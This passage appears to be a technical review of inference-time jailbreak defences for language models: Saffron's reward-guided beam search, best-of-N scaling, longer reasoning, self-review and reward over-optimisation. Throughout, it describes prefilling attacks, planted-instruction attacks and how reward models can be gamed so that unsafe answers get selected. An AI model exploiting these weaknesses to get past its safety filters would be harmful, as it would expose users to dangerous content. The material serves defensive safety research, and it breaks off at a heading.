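This kind of reward model is older than Saffron. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (July 2024), Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens trained one to make text less toxic. Their model closely matched the slower one of Deng and Raffel, with one call per token instead of k. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (February 2025), Rashid, Wu and colleagues presented FaRMA, which cut the average generation time on a summarisation task from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey from the month before Saffron, describes both. Qiu and colleagues cite neither paper, and their claim to a new type of reward model is too strong. Their contribution is to use the idea in a beam search against jailbreaks, with added safeguards and caching.

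FaRMA also scores a partial answer by the estimated reward of its best possible ending, rather than the average over endings. The search therefore keeps an opening that leads to both very good and very bad answers. This is risky for safety because the search may miss the good ending and return the harmful one. Saffron's MRM instead approximates Llama Guard's score for the text so far, which is closer to present harm than to expected harm.

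The vector also ties the MRM to one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 share a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An operator who switched to a policy model with a different tokenizer would need a new MRM but could keep a PRM that scores plain text.

### How the beam moves forward

The search keeps N partial answers. For each one, it first limits the next token to the policy model's *top-p* tokens, which are the most probable tokens, added in descending order until their total probability reaches p (0.8 in the experiments). If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the first three are eligible. This restriction is meant to keep the text grammatical and coherent.

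The MRM then scores all eligible tokens with one call per partial answer. From all the resulting continuations, the search keeps the N with the highest rewards:

B′ = the N continuations sa with the highest M(s)ₐ, for s in B and a in the top-p tokens of s

Here B is the current beam and B′ the next one.

Saffron uses probability only to decide which tokens are eligible, then selects among them by reward. It will choose a token with a probability of 0.15 over one with 0.5 if the first has even a slightly higher reward. Because selection involves no random sampling, the search can't escape a bad opening by chance, as best-of-N can. Suppose a refusal would have to begin with a token that has a probability of 1 per cent and lies outside the top-p set. With 32 independent samples from the full distribution, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one has that token at that position. Saffron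 would never choose it there, however high its reward. This is a limitation after a strong prefill, when the words that begin a refusal may all be improbable. Raising p might help, but reducing the reward model's compute doesn't.

### Training on observed tokens only

Training the whole reward vector directly would be impractical, because scoring every vocabulary token at 4 million positions in a text collection would take about 500 billion PRM calls. Most of those tokens would also make no sense as continuations. Training only on the top-p tokens would still take several calls per position.

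Qiu and colleagues instead train only the entry for the token that actually comes next in the text. They call this *partial supervision*. For a text y₁, y₂, …, the loss at position t is

loss = ( M(y₁…yₜ₋₁)_{yₜ} − R(y₁…yₜ) )²

The first term is the score the MRM predicts for the observed token from the text before it, and the second is the PRM's score for the text with that token included. If the text contains "to make a cake", training adjusts the entry for "cake" but has no direct target for "bomb" or "plan". The MRM must learn about "bomb" from other passages that contain the word.

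The texts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama Guard 3 1B scored every partial text in advance, producing Safety4M, a dataset of 4 million token-level rewards. Qiu and colleagues then turned Llama Guard itself into the MRM with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also trained the output layer's bias, a single number added to each token's score, but kept the layer's weights frozen. They trained for one pass over the data and used at most the first 128 tokens of each conversation, so the MRM learned little about long exchanges.

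Troshin and colleagues describe this kind of training as filling in a huge table with one row per text and one column per token. Most rows have a single known entry. The model can fill in the rest only if the table has a fairly simple structure, because it computes each row from a limited number of internal values. Llama Guard 3 1B uses 2,048 values, far fewer than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. A rule that permits a different surname after every first name would be hard to represent this way. The toxicity data in their experiments had a simple enough structure, and learning from a slower reward model worked slightly better than learning from the original labels. That supports Saffron's approach, but whether a text is a jailbreak may depend on context more than toxicity does.

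Qiu and colleagues tested the MRM by comparing its predictions with Llama Guard's scores, which ranged from −10 to 10. Most predictions were within 1 point. This is limited evidence that the MRM can guide the search, because one more token usually changes the safety of a text only slightly. A model that ignored the next token and predicted the score of the text so far might also do well. The search depends on the differences in score between possible next tokens, which may often be smaller than 1 point. A more informative test would run Llama Guard on every top-p token for new partial answers and check how often the MRM ranks the tokens in the same order.

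Even a perfect imitation would copy Llama Guard's mistakes. On Meta's internal English test, Fedorov and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 1B wrongly flagged 9 per cent of safe texts and had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 4 per cent and 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Those results are for ordinary moderation, and a search is a harder test of the scores because it looks for text that scores well.

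### Barring tokens that never appeared in training

Some tokens never occur in the training texts at all, including many from languages other than English. The MRM still produces a reward for them, and Qiu and colleagues prove that part of this reward never received any training. The MRM computes the reward for token a as

M(s)ₐ = wₐ · f(s) + bₐ

where f(s) represents the text so far, wₐ is the token's frozen row of output weights, and bₐ is its bias. The loss at each position contains only the entry for the observed token. If a is never the observed token, bₐ never appears in the loss, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its starting value.

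The remaining part, wₐ · f(s), does change during training, but only to fit the rewards of other tokens. The total for an unseen token could therefore be high by accident, and the search would then tend to choose that token because it picks the highest rewards. Saffron prevents this by setting the reward of every unseen token to minus infinity. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from fixed records and avoids actions that the records don't cover.

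The proof shows that training gives these rewards no support, but it doesn't show how wrong they are. It also doesn't cover rare tokens. A token that occurs once in 4 million positions is not banned, although its reward may be almost as unreliable as that of an unseen token.

If the training texts are in English, the ban stops the policy model from using many of the tokens it would need to answer in Chinese or Arabic. Troshin and colleagues instead train the predicted effect of randomly chosen tokens towards zero, so that an unfamiliar token gets about the same reward as the text before it. This made their generated text more fluent and kept toxicity about as low. It would let a multilingual assistant keep its vocabulary, but the assistant could then also produce unfamiliar harmful tokens. Qiu and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

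### Sharing computation through a prefix tree

The other saving comes from text that several candidates share. For each token it processes, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. Ordinary caching avoids recomputing them within one answer. But many answers in a beam start with the same words, so keeping a separate cache for each answer would mean computing and storing the same numbers repeatedly.

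Saffron keeps one cache, stored as a *trie*, or prefix tree. Each node holds the keys and values for one token, and the path from the root to a node represents a partial answer. When two answers diverge, the tree branches, and both answers share the cached keys and values from before the branch. The scheme simplifies two earlier caching methods from 2025.

If two 32-token answers share their first 20 tokens, separate caches hold 64 entries, while the tree holds 44 because it stores the shared tokens once. The tree also reduces the work of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. That work grows roughly with the square of the length, so it falls from 32² + 32² = 2,048 units to 2,048 − 20² = 1,648.

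For N answers s₁, …, s_N, Qiu and colleagues prove that the memory needed is of the order of

Σ |sᵢ| − max Σ LCP(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

where |sᵢ| is the length of an answer and LCP is the length of the beginning that two neighbouring answers share. The maximum is over all ways of ordering the answers, and alphabetical order achieves it. The formula for attention time is the same with every length squared.

Unlike the MRM, the tree doesn't change which answer the search selects. It can also help other methods, such as best-of-N, whose samples share at least the request and the prefilled words. Qiu and colleagues used the same caching for best-of-N in their scaling comparison, which makes Saffron's advantage there more credible.

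### Results at equal compute

For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave every method about as much compute as best-of-32. They used Harmful HEx-PHI and Ai2 Refusals, a set of 200 dangerous or offensive prompts with answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under the prefilling attack.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS (DeAL) | 43.5% | 79.4% |
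| Beam search (Rebase) | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron reduced ASR by 17 percentage points more than best-of-N on Harmful HEx-PHI and by 11 points more on Ai2 Refusals. If the Harmful HEx-PHI result covers all 330 prompts, the gap there is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on Ai2 Refusals, the smaller set, is about two and a half times its standard error. Two in five attacks on Harmful HEx-PHI still succeeded, so Saffron didn't make this policy model safe against a crude attack. Wider searches reduced the rate further.

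Saffron needed about 60 TFLOP to bring ASR down to around 40 per cent, and best-of-N needed about 190. This threefold saving is much less certain than the results in the table, because it comes from the 10 per cent subset, which has 32 prompts. At that sample size, an ASR of 40 per cent has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. The best-of-N curve is fairly flat in this range, so a small error in ASR could change the estimated saving a lot.

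Only about a quarter of the compute seems to have gone into writing answers. In a post about the paper, Qiu and colleagues report 59.7 TFLOP for the result on Ai2 Refusals. By the rule of thumb, writing 32 answers of 32 tokens takes about 16 TFLOP, and running Llama Guard over them takes about 2.5. Most of the rest probably went into processing requests and the guard model's instructions. With longer answers, this fixed compute would be a smaller share of the total, which could increase or reduce the advantage over best-of-N.

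### Short answers and an unnamed judge

A limit of 32 tokens is roughly two sentences. A policy model can fill that with a warning or a general introduction before giving the dangerous details. Saffron may encourage this, because its reward favours text that looks safe so far. The undefended model usually produced something harmful within the limit, so the test measures a real effect. But it can't distinguish answers that Saffron made safe from answers in which it only delayed the harm. Letting the policy model continue to a few hundred tokens would separate the two cases.

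The prefill was also short, and attackers can supply far more than ten tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues had a jailbroken model write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, which gave them prefills of almost any length. Like the trained defence of Qi and colleagues, Saffron might weaken as the prefill grows, because refusals would become less likely to fall within the top-p tokens. Qiu and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks that disguise the request. Those could be harder to defend against because a disguised request may mislead the reward model as well, whereas a prefilling attack leaves the request undisguised for the reward model to use.

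Qi and colleagues' defence was an obvious baseline for attack success rate, since they designed it for this attack and tested it on the same data. But the Saffron paper compares only the wording of the two methods' answers, not their attack success rates. Comparing over-refusal would also have been useful, since Zhang and colleagues found that the trained defence refused 12.8 per cent of XSTest prompts.

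Qiu and colleagues write that researchers usually have a separate language model assess safety, but they don't name the one that produced their ASR figures, which is the most important missing detail. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 with the same dataset. If Qiu and colleagues did too, the results are good evidence that Saffron's answers were safer. If the judge was Llama Guard 3 1B, the results have the same weakness as InferenceGuard's, because the search was optimising an imitation of the judge's scores. Qiu and colleagues also excluded the prefilled words from the safety evaluation. This is reasonable because the attacker wrote them, but it means that a harmless continuation of a harmful opening counts as safe.

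No other group seems to have published a replication. One would take fairly little compute, because the models are small and the answers short. The best first step would be to have a different model rejudge the selected answers and people rejudge a sample of them.

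## How much safer answers become as sampling grows

With a perfect reward model and independent samples, best-of-N fails with probability p^N, where p is the chance that a single answer is unsafe. At p = 0.5, the failure rate is 0.4 per cent with eight samples and less than 0.002 per cent with 16. Real searches improve far more slowly, and one likely reason is that p differs greatly between requests.

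### Hard requests dominate the failures

Suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ p^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

| Samples N | Every request has p = 0.5 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 6% |
| 64 | Almost 0 | 1.5% |

A single sample is equally risky in both cases, but eight samples still leave 11 per cent of requests with an unsafe answer in the second case. Cutting that share to 1 per cent takes 99 samples, compared with seven when every request has p = 0.5.

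The first few samples usually include a safe answer to requests that the model usually refuses, so the remaining failures are mostly on requests that it nearly always complies with. After eight samples, 61 per cent of the failures come from requests where p, the chance that a single sample is unsafe, is above 0.9. These make up only a tenth of all requests. A request with p = 0.99 needs 458 samples before its failure rate falls to 1 per cent.

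How quickly failures decline in the long run depends on how many requests have p, the chance that a single sampled answer is unsafe, close to 1. If the density of requests near p = 1 is proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the number of samples. If p is spread evenly across requests, b = 1 and doubling N roughly halves the failure rate. With b = 0.25, far more requests have p close to 1, and doubling N removes only 16 per cent of the failures. If the model always fails on some requests, sampling can't reduce the failure rate below their share of all requests.

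Dangerous errors can be concentrated in a small share of questions, as a medical benchmark shows. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 open models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement. The models chose such an option 12 per cent of the time on average, but the 15 worst questions, 7.5 per cent of the total, accounted for about 46 per cent of these errors. On one question, 33 of the 34 models chose a marked option. These figures compare different models, not repeated samples from one model, but they show that some questions are much harder than others and that models tend to fail on the same ones.

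### What Saffron gained from a wider beam

Qiu and colleagues measured how the attack success rate (ASR) against Saffron changed with beam width on Harmful HEx-PHI. Without a defence, the prefilling attack succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time. The last three columns are calculations for comparison.

| Width | Measured ASR | Same p for every request | Straight line | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
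| 1 | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 68.4% | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 65.1% |
| 8 | 55.8% | 21.9% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| 16 | 49.7% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| 32 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| 64 | 33.6% | Almost 0 | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 1,024 | – | Almost 0 | 1% | 17% |

The measured attack success rate (ASR) falls by about 8 percentage points with each doubling of width. At width 16, it was ten times the rate expected (below 5 per cent) if the width-1 rate applied to every request and the candidates were independent.

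Qiu and colleagues describe the trend as logarithmic, like one that other researchers found for reasoning tasks. A straight line against log N fits the data well, but the trend can't continue indefinitely, because the line would reach zero at a width of about 1,100 and then become negative.

The last column assumes independent candidates and lets p vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its average failure rate is

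E[p^N] = the product of (a + k)/(a + b + k) for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

With a = 1.2 and b = 0.25, chosen here to fit the measurements, the curve is within about 2 points of every measured value. It fits at least as well as the straight line, but at a width of 1,024 it predicts an ASR of 17 per cent, while the line predicts 1 per cent. The published rates match whole numbers of successes out of 330 prompts, which implies standard errors of up to 2.8 points, so the measurements are too imprecise to show which fit is better. An operator who needs a very low failure rate would have to measure it at the width they plan to use.

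These comparisons are only descriptive because the candidates in a beam are not independent. Many share the same opening, so 64 partial answers amount to far fewer than 64 independent attempts. Saffron uses rewards to choose tokens even at width 1, which is probably why its ASR at that width is already below the undefended rate. The slow improvement could come from hard requests, similar candidates or errors in the reward model. Researchers could measure the effect of hard requests by drawing 64 independent answers to each prompt, having a reliable judge label them, and estimating p per prompt. This would also show how well best-of-N could do with a perfect reward model.

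### Why STAIR and Saffron reached different conclusions about beam search

STAIR's experiments suggest that beam search makes answers safer, while Saffron's suggest that ordinary beam search is a poor use of compute. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the baselines, since STAIR compared beam search with a single greedy answer and Saffron compared it with best-of-N at equal compute. In both papers, beam search was safer than no search but did not clearly beat best-of-N. Three differences in the experiments help explain why beam search fell so far behind best-of-N in Saffron's tests.

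STAIR's search chooses between whole reasoning steps, using a PRM trained on values from the model's own search trees. The searches in Saffron's comparison choose between tokens, using a guard model trained on complete conversations. A single token usually gives the guard model little new evidence about whether the answer will be safe.

The policy models also differed greatly before any search. STAIR's model had been through several rounds of safety training, and it reasoned before answering, which gave it a chance to detect a disguised request. Llama 3 8B had only ordinary safety training, much of which the prefilling attack bypassed. A search should therefore find more safe continuations with STAIR's model than with Llama 3 8B.

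*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that inference compute in general adds more robustness to models that are already robust. Its explanation is that models use extra compute best when the parts of an attack resemble their training data. When the researchers weakened attacks to bring them closer to that data, less robust models also benefited from extra compute. This is only indirect support, because the experiments test how well models follow defensive instructions, not how well a reward model chooses between answers.

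STAIR's compute measure leaves out the PRM, which is as large as the policy model. With full caching, the PRM processes each new step once, so including it roughly doubles the compute for both best-of-8 and beam search. Without caching, the PRM has to reprocess each partial answer after every step of beam search. For a four-step answer with eight candidates per step, it would process 80 steps in beam search and 32 in best-of-8. The policy model generates another 32 steps in either case, bringing the totals to 112 and 64, so beam search would use 75 per cent more compute for about the same gain in safety.

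Qiu and colleagues include reward-model calls in their totals. A fair test would run STAIR's trained model and an ordinary Llama under the same attacks, count all calls, and use best-of-N as the baseline.

### Spending the compute on longer reasoning

A model can also reason for longer before answering instead of writing more answers, but reasoning alone doesn't guarantee safety in small models. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the original Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, its goodness score on StrongReject fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.38. Four open reasoning models based on 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored between 0.30 and 0.44 on the PAIR jailbreak, while STAIR's trained model scored 0.79 without search.

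The best-known evidence for longer reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. Both models are now outdated. The researchers did not train them against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

Longer reasoning worked best when the rule was unambiguous. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker inserted text to make them give a wrong answer. In another, they had to use a web page containing planted instructions to answer a question. In many of these tests, the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned longer.

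Results on harmful requests were mixed. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 prompts from StrongReject and averaged the goodness scores of the worst tenth of the answers to each prompt. This average rose almost steadily as the model reasoned longer. But longer reasoning made little difference against an attacking program that could rewrite a request up to 25 times using feedback from its failures. The program often removed the harmful intent from the request, so the model could give related information without breaking its policy. The grader still compared the answer with the original harmful prompt and could count the attack as successful.

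Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

At the lowest level, the testers needed 11 attempts per success on average, and 36 per cent of the prompts that had succeeded at other levels also worked. At the three middle levels, they needed 15 to 17 attempts, and the share of prompts that carried over from other levels fell from 30 to 20 per cent. At the highest level, they needed 22.6 attempts, and 19 per cent of prompts carried over. With only 20 successes per level, the average of 22.6 has a standard error of about 5 if every attempt is equally likely to succeed, so the small differences in attempts among the middle levels could easily be due to chance. Attackers can keep trying against any of these defences, so a lower success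 rate per attempt may only delay them.

Later work on open models confirms the weak effect on harmful requests. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped the reasoning at a set number of tokens, or added the word "Wait" if the model was about to finish early. As this number rose from 100 to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. But the share of harmful requests that models refused hardly changed, and for Qwen3 8B it stayed at around 70 per cent.

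These figures count only the final answer. When the researchers judged the reasoning itself, more compute made the results worse. For harmful requests, the share of safe outputs fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as compute grew. For planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model's share fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent.

A simple calculation explains the direction of this effect. If each reasoning token has at least a probability q of being harmful, given that the earlier ones were safe, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least

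1 − (1 − q)^L

If each token independently has a probability q = 0.0001 of introducing harmful content, the probability that visible reasoning contains any is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. Longer reasoning is riskier because a single harmful passage makes it unsafe. Best-of-N becomes safer with more samples because it needs only one safe answer. Hiding the reasoning avoids part of the problem, but Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that a model may use tools while it reasons.

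### Checking the answer while writing it

Self-review uses extra compute to check a single answer as the model writes it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduced Progressive Self-Reflection, in which the policy model pauses every 32 tokens. The program then prompts the model to judge whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compares the probabilities of those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the program returns to the last checkpoint that passed and samples again, or gives a safe fallback answer. This is a form of search in which the policy model also serves as the PRM.

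The reported reductions in ASR are large:

| Model | Without self-review | With self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 89.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 77.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety-trained | 44.4% | 3.8% |

These results show that a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model can often recognise harmful text it has just written, even without safety training. Showing that self-review is better than Saffron would require testing both with the same attacks, answer lengths and judge. Self-review preserved performance on summarisation, general knowledge and mathematics, though these tasks are a weak test of over-refusal.

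More rounds of review improve safety but cost more. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the request and the first few tokens how many checks an answer needs. Adapting the compute to the request makes sense when difficulty varies so much. Best-of-N could do something similar by stopping at the first answer that passes a safety threshold. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model is perfect, the average number of samples is

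1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

With a limit of eight, this is 2.7 samples per request, and the failure rate is still 11 per cent.

Developers can also train a model to review its own text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular safety reflections during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model continued to review its text after a prefilling attack, and the reviews were hard to suppress with an attack that searches for a harmful suffix. Regular reviews address the weakness of a refusal that appears only in the first few words, but the developer has to plan for them before training the model, whereas an operator can add a reward model later.

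Putting earlier high-scoring answers in the context can also help the model write better ones. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, prove that independent best-of-N sampling is suboptimal if the policy model imitates a mixture of different writers. Suppose one writer in ten is cautious and gives the best answer half the time, while the others never do. Each independent sample then has a 5 per cent chance of being that answer, so finding it takes 20 samples on average. If the high-scoring answers in the context lead the model to imitate only the cautious writer, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the average falls to two further samples. However, the search must first find answers that score well enough to include, and the paper doesn't test the method on safety.

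### Majority votes on medical advice

Two medical studies from 2026 used repeated sampling without a safety model and reached opposite results. Wind and colleagues tested majority voting on eight of their models, usually with 20 samples per question. The rate of high-risk errors fell only from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent when the models received just the question, and from 7.4 to 6.9 per cent when they also received retrieved reference text. It stayed at 2.8 per cent when they received a doctor's explanation with one misleading sentence added.

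Majority voting helps only if the model usually answers correctly. On a question with one right and one wrong option, if each sample is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority of 20 samples is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If each sample is wrong 70 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 95 per cent of the time. Selecting with a perfect safety model would fail only if all 20 samples were wrong, which happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time even in the second case.

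Even a perfect safety model might not have helped much here, because the samples were so similar. When the models received only the question, the average agreement between samples was 96.7, on a scale where 100 means that every sample chose the same option. Better information had a much larger effect. Across all 34 models, high-risk errors fell from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent when the models received explanations written by doctors who knew the right answer. That result is an upper limit, because no real system could have such explanations for every question.

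Voting did much better in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 real cases, adding a doctor's misleading reasoning and harmful recommendations to the case details. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect on how often the models repeated the harmful advice, although the reasoning versions of GPT-5 repeated less of it than the version without reasoning. For voting, the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs.

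| Possible harm | Harmful advice repeated, single runs | After the majority filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The difference probably comes from the task. The radiology models had to choose one option and usually chose the same one each time. In the second study, the models wrote lists of recommendations that varied between runs, so the filter could remove a harmful item without needing a replacement. The filter would also remove useful recommendations that a model makes in fewer than half of its runs.

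## How selection can favour unsafe answers that the safety model misses

Real reward models sometimes give an unsafe answer a very high score. Every extra sample is another chance to draw such an answer, and best-of-N returns it whenever its score is the highest. Extra samples can therefore make the chosen answer less safe, whereas with a perfect reward model they would at worst waste compute.

Suppose half of the policy model's answers to a request are unsafe and get low scores, and 49 per cent are safe and score well. The remaining 1 per cent are unsafe, but the reward model scores them above everything else. Best-of-N fails if the sample contains at least one of these overrated answers, or if it contains nothing but low-scoring unsafe ones:

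P(failure) = (1 − 0.99^N) + 0.5^N

| Samples N | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The failure rate is lowest with six samples. Drawing more raises the chance of including an unsafe answer that the safety model overrates by more than it lowers the chance of having no safe answer. Researchers use the term *reward over-optimisation* when selecting more strongly for a learned score eventually makes the true result worse.

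### When noise becomes harmful

Errors in the scores don't always have this effect. If a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z with an average of zero, and both follow a normal distribution, then an answer with score s has an average true quality of

μ + (s − μ) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where μ is the average quality. With equal variances, half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best of 100 answers would score about 3.5 above average and really be about 1.8 above it. More samples would still help, only less than the scores suggest. For true quality to fall, the errors must be especially large among the highest-scoring answers.

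Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from which this formula comes, showed that quality does fall in practice. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences and then selected answers written by GPT-3 models. As N grew, the large model's score for the selected answers rose and then fell, following

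R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the policy model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and then checked it at up to 60,000 samples.

The fall is gradual because the divergence under best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. If the peak is at 150 samples, the score the formula predicts doesn't return to its starting value until N is over 20 million. These scores measured general preference rather than safety, and for safety a few bad selections can matter more than the average score.

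More training data moves the peak slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They also proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, the gain from selection is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

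Here σ is the spread of true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. In the experiments, the best gain grew roughly with √ln M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40 per cent, so making heavy sampling worthwhile by collecting more comparisons would take a great many of them.

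Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. They state that average true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows, so if it rises and then falls, it never rises again. Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. For example, suppose an answer's true reward is 1 + u/2 − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, where u is the share of answers that score below it. The average then rises from N = 1 to 2, falls until N = 29, and rises again. The claim holds if true reward has at most one turning point as the score increases.

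The best number of answers to sample, N, can differ between requests. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing N also needs true rewards for a sample of answers, so an operator would first have to get reliable safety labels for them.

### Why rare safe answers make errors worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain over-optimisation through *coverage*, which describes how often the policy model writes the answers that an ideal selection rule would return. They measure it with

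C = E[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π₀ is the policy model's distribution, π* is the ideal one, and the average is over answers from π*. If the ideal rule returns only safe answers, in the proportions in which the policy model writes them, C is 1 divided by the share of safe answers. A jailbreak that leaves one answer in 100 safe therefore gives C = 100. A high value means poor coverage.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the policy model's own answers. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples and scores answers will, in some cases, fall short of the ideal by at least ¼ · √(Cε²). Here C is inversely proportional to the share of safe answers, so a jailbreak that cuts that share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent doubles the minimum shortfall, even if the reward model is no less accurate.

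For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants, their upper bound on the loss is

C · ln(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

The first term falls as the sample becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely. An error on very rare answers, which hardly affects the average, can therefore dominate. If we also ignore the logarithm, C = 10 and ε = 0.01 give a bound of 0.2 at 100 samples, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1 at 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss actually grows with √N.

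InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, draws the answer at random with a limited preference for high scores. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In a test on school mathematics with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, it helped most, relative to best-of-N, when the reward model was weak. With a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within its margin of error. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 12.4 per cent.

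### Safety hacking: the filter's mistakes compete on helpfulness

When a system filters answers by safety and then ranks them by helpfulness, the ranking can favour unsafe answers that the filter missed, even though the safety score only has to pass a threshold. Wachi and colleagues study this problem, called *safety hacking*. The term doesn't imply an attacker or any intention in the model.

Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and has a helpfulness score above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for every t,

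P(unsafe answer selected) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

The first term is the probability that no safe answer that passes the filter scores above t. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which no unsafe answer does either. In the remaining cases, at least one unsafe answer scores above t and every safe one scores lower, so the system selects an unsafe answer.

Suppose 1 per cent of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. If t is the highest safe score, Ψ_A is 0 and Ψ_B is 0.01, so the bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which gives 63 per cent for 100 samples and 99 per cent for 500. If one safe answer in 1,000 also scores above t, the bound for 100 samples is still 57 per cent.

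Their matching upper bound shows that more samples can also make the system safer. If 1 per cent of answers are safe answers that pass the filter and outscore every unsafe answer, the failure rate with N samples is at most 0.99^N, which is 37 per cent for 100 samples and under 1 per cent for 500. The effect of drawing more samples depends on whether safe or unsafe answers have more of the very highest helpfulness scores.

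The general condition for near-certain failure doesn't require safe scores to have a maximum. It requires a score level t_N for each N such that, as N grows,

N · Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N · Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞

The expected number of such answers in the sample is N · Ψ. So as N grows, the expected number of safe answers above t_N shrinks towards zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones above it grows without limit. The probability of selecting an unsafe answer therefore approaches 1.

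Selection can favour unsafe answers that the safety model misses if, for example, the helpfulness model's errors have roughly normal upper tails with a wider spread for unsafe answers than for safe ones. As the number of sampled answers, N, grows, one of these unsafe answers will eventually have the highest score, even if they are rarer and truly less helpful. But the highest error grows only with √ln N, so this may take a very large sample.

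### Why average accuracy isn't enough

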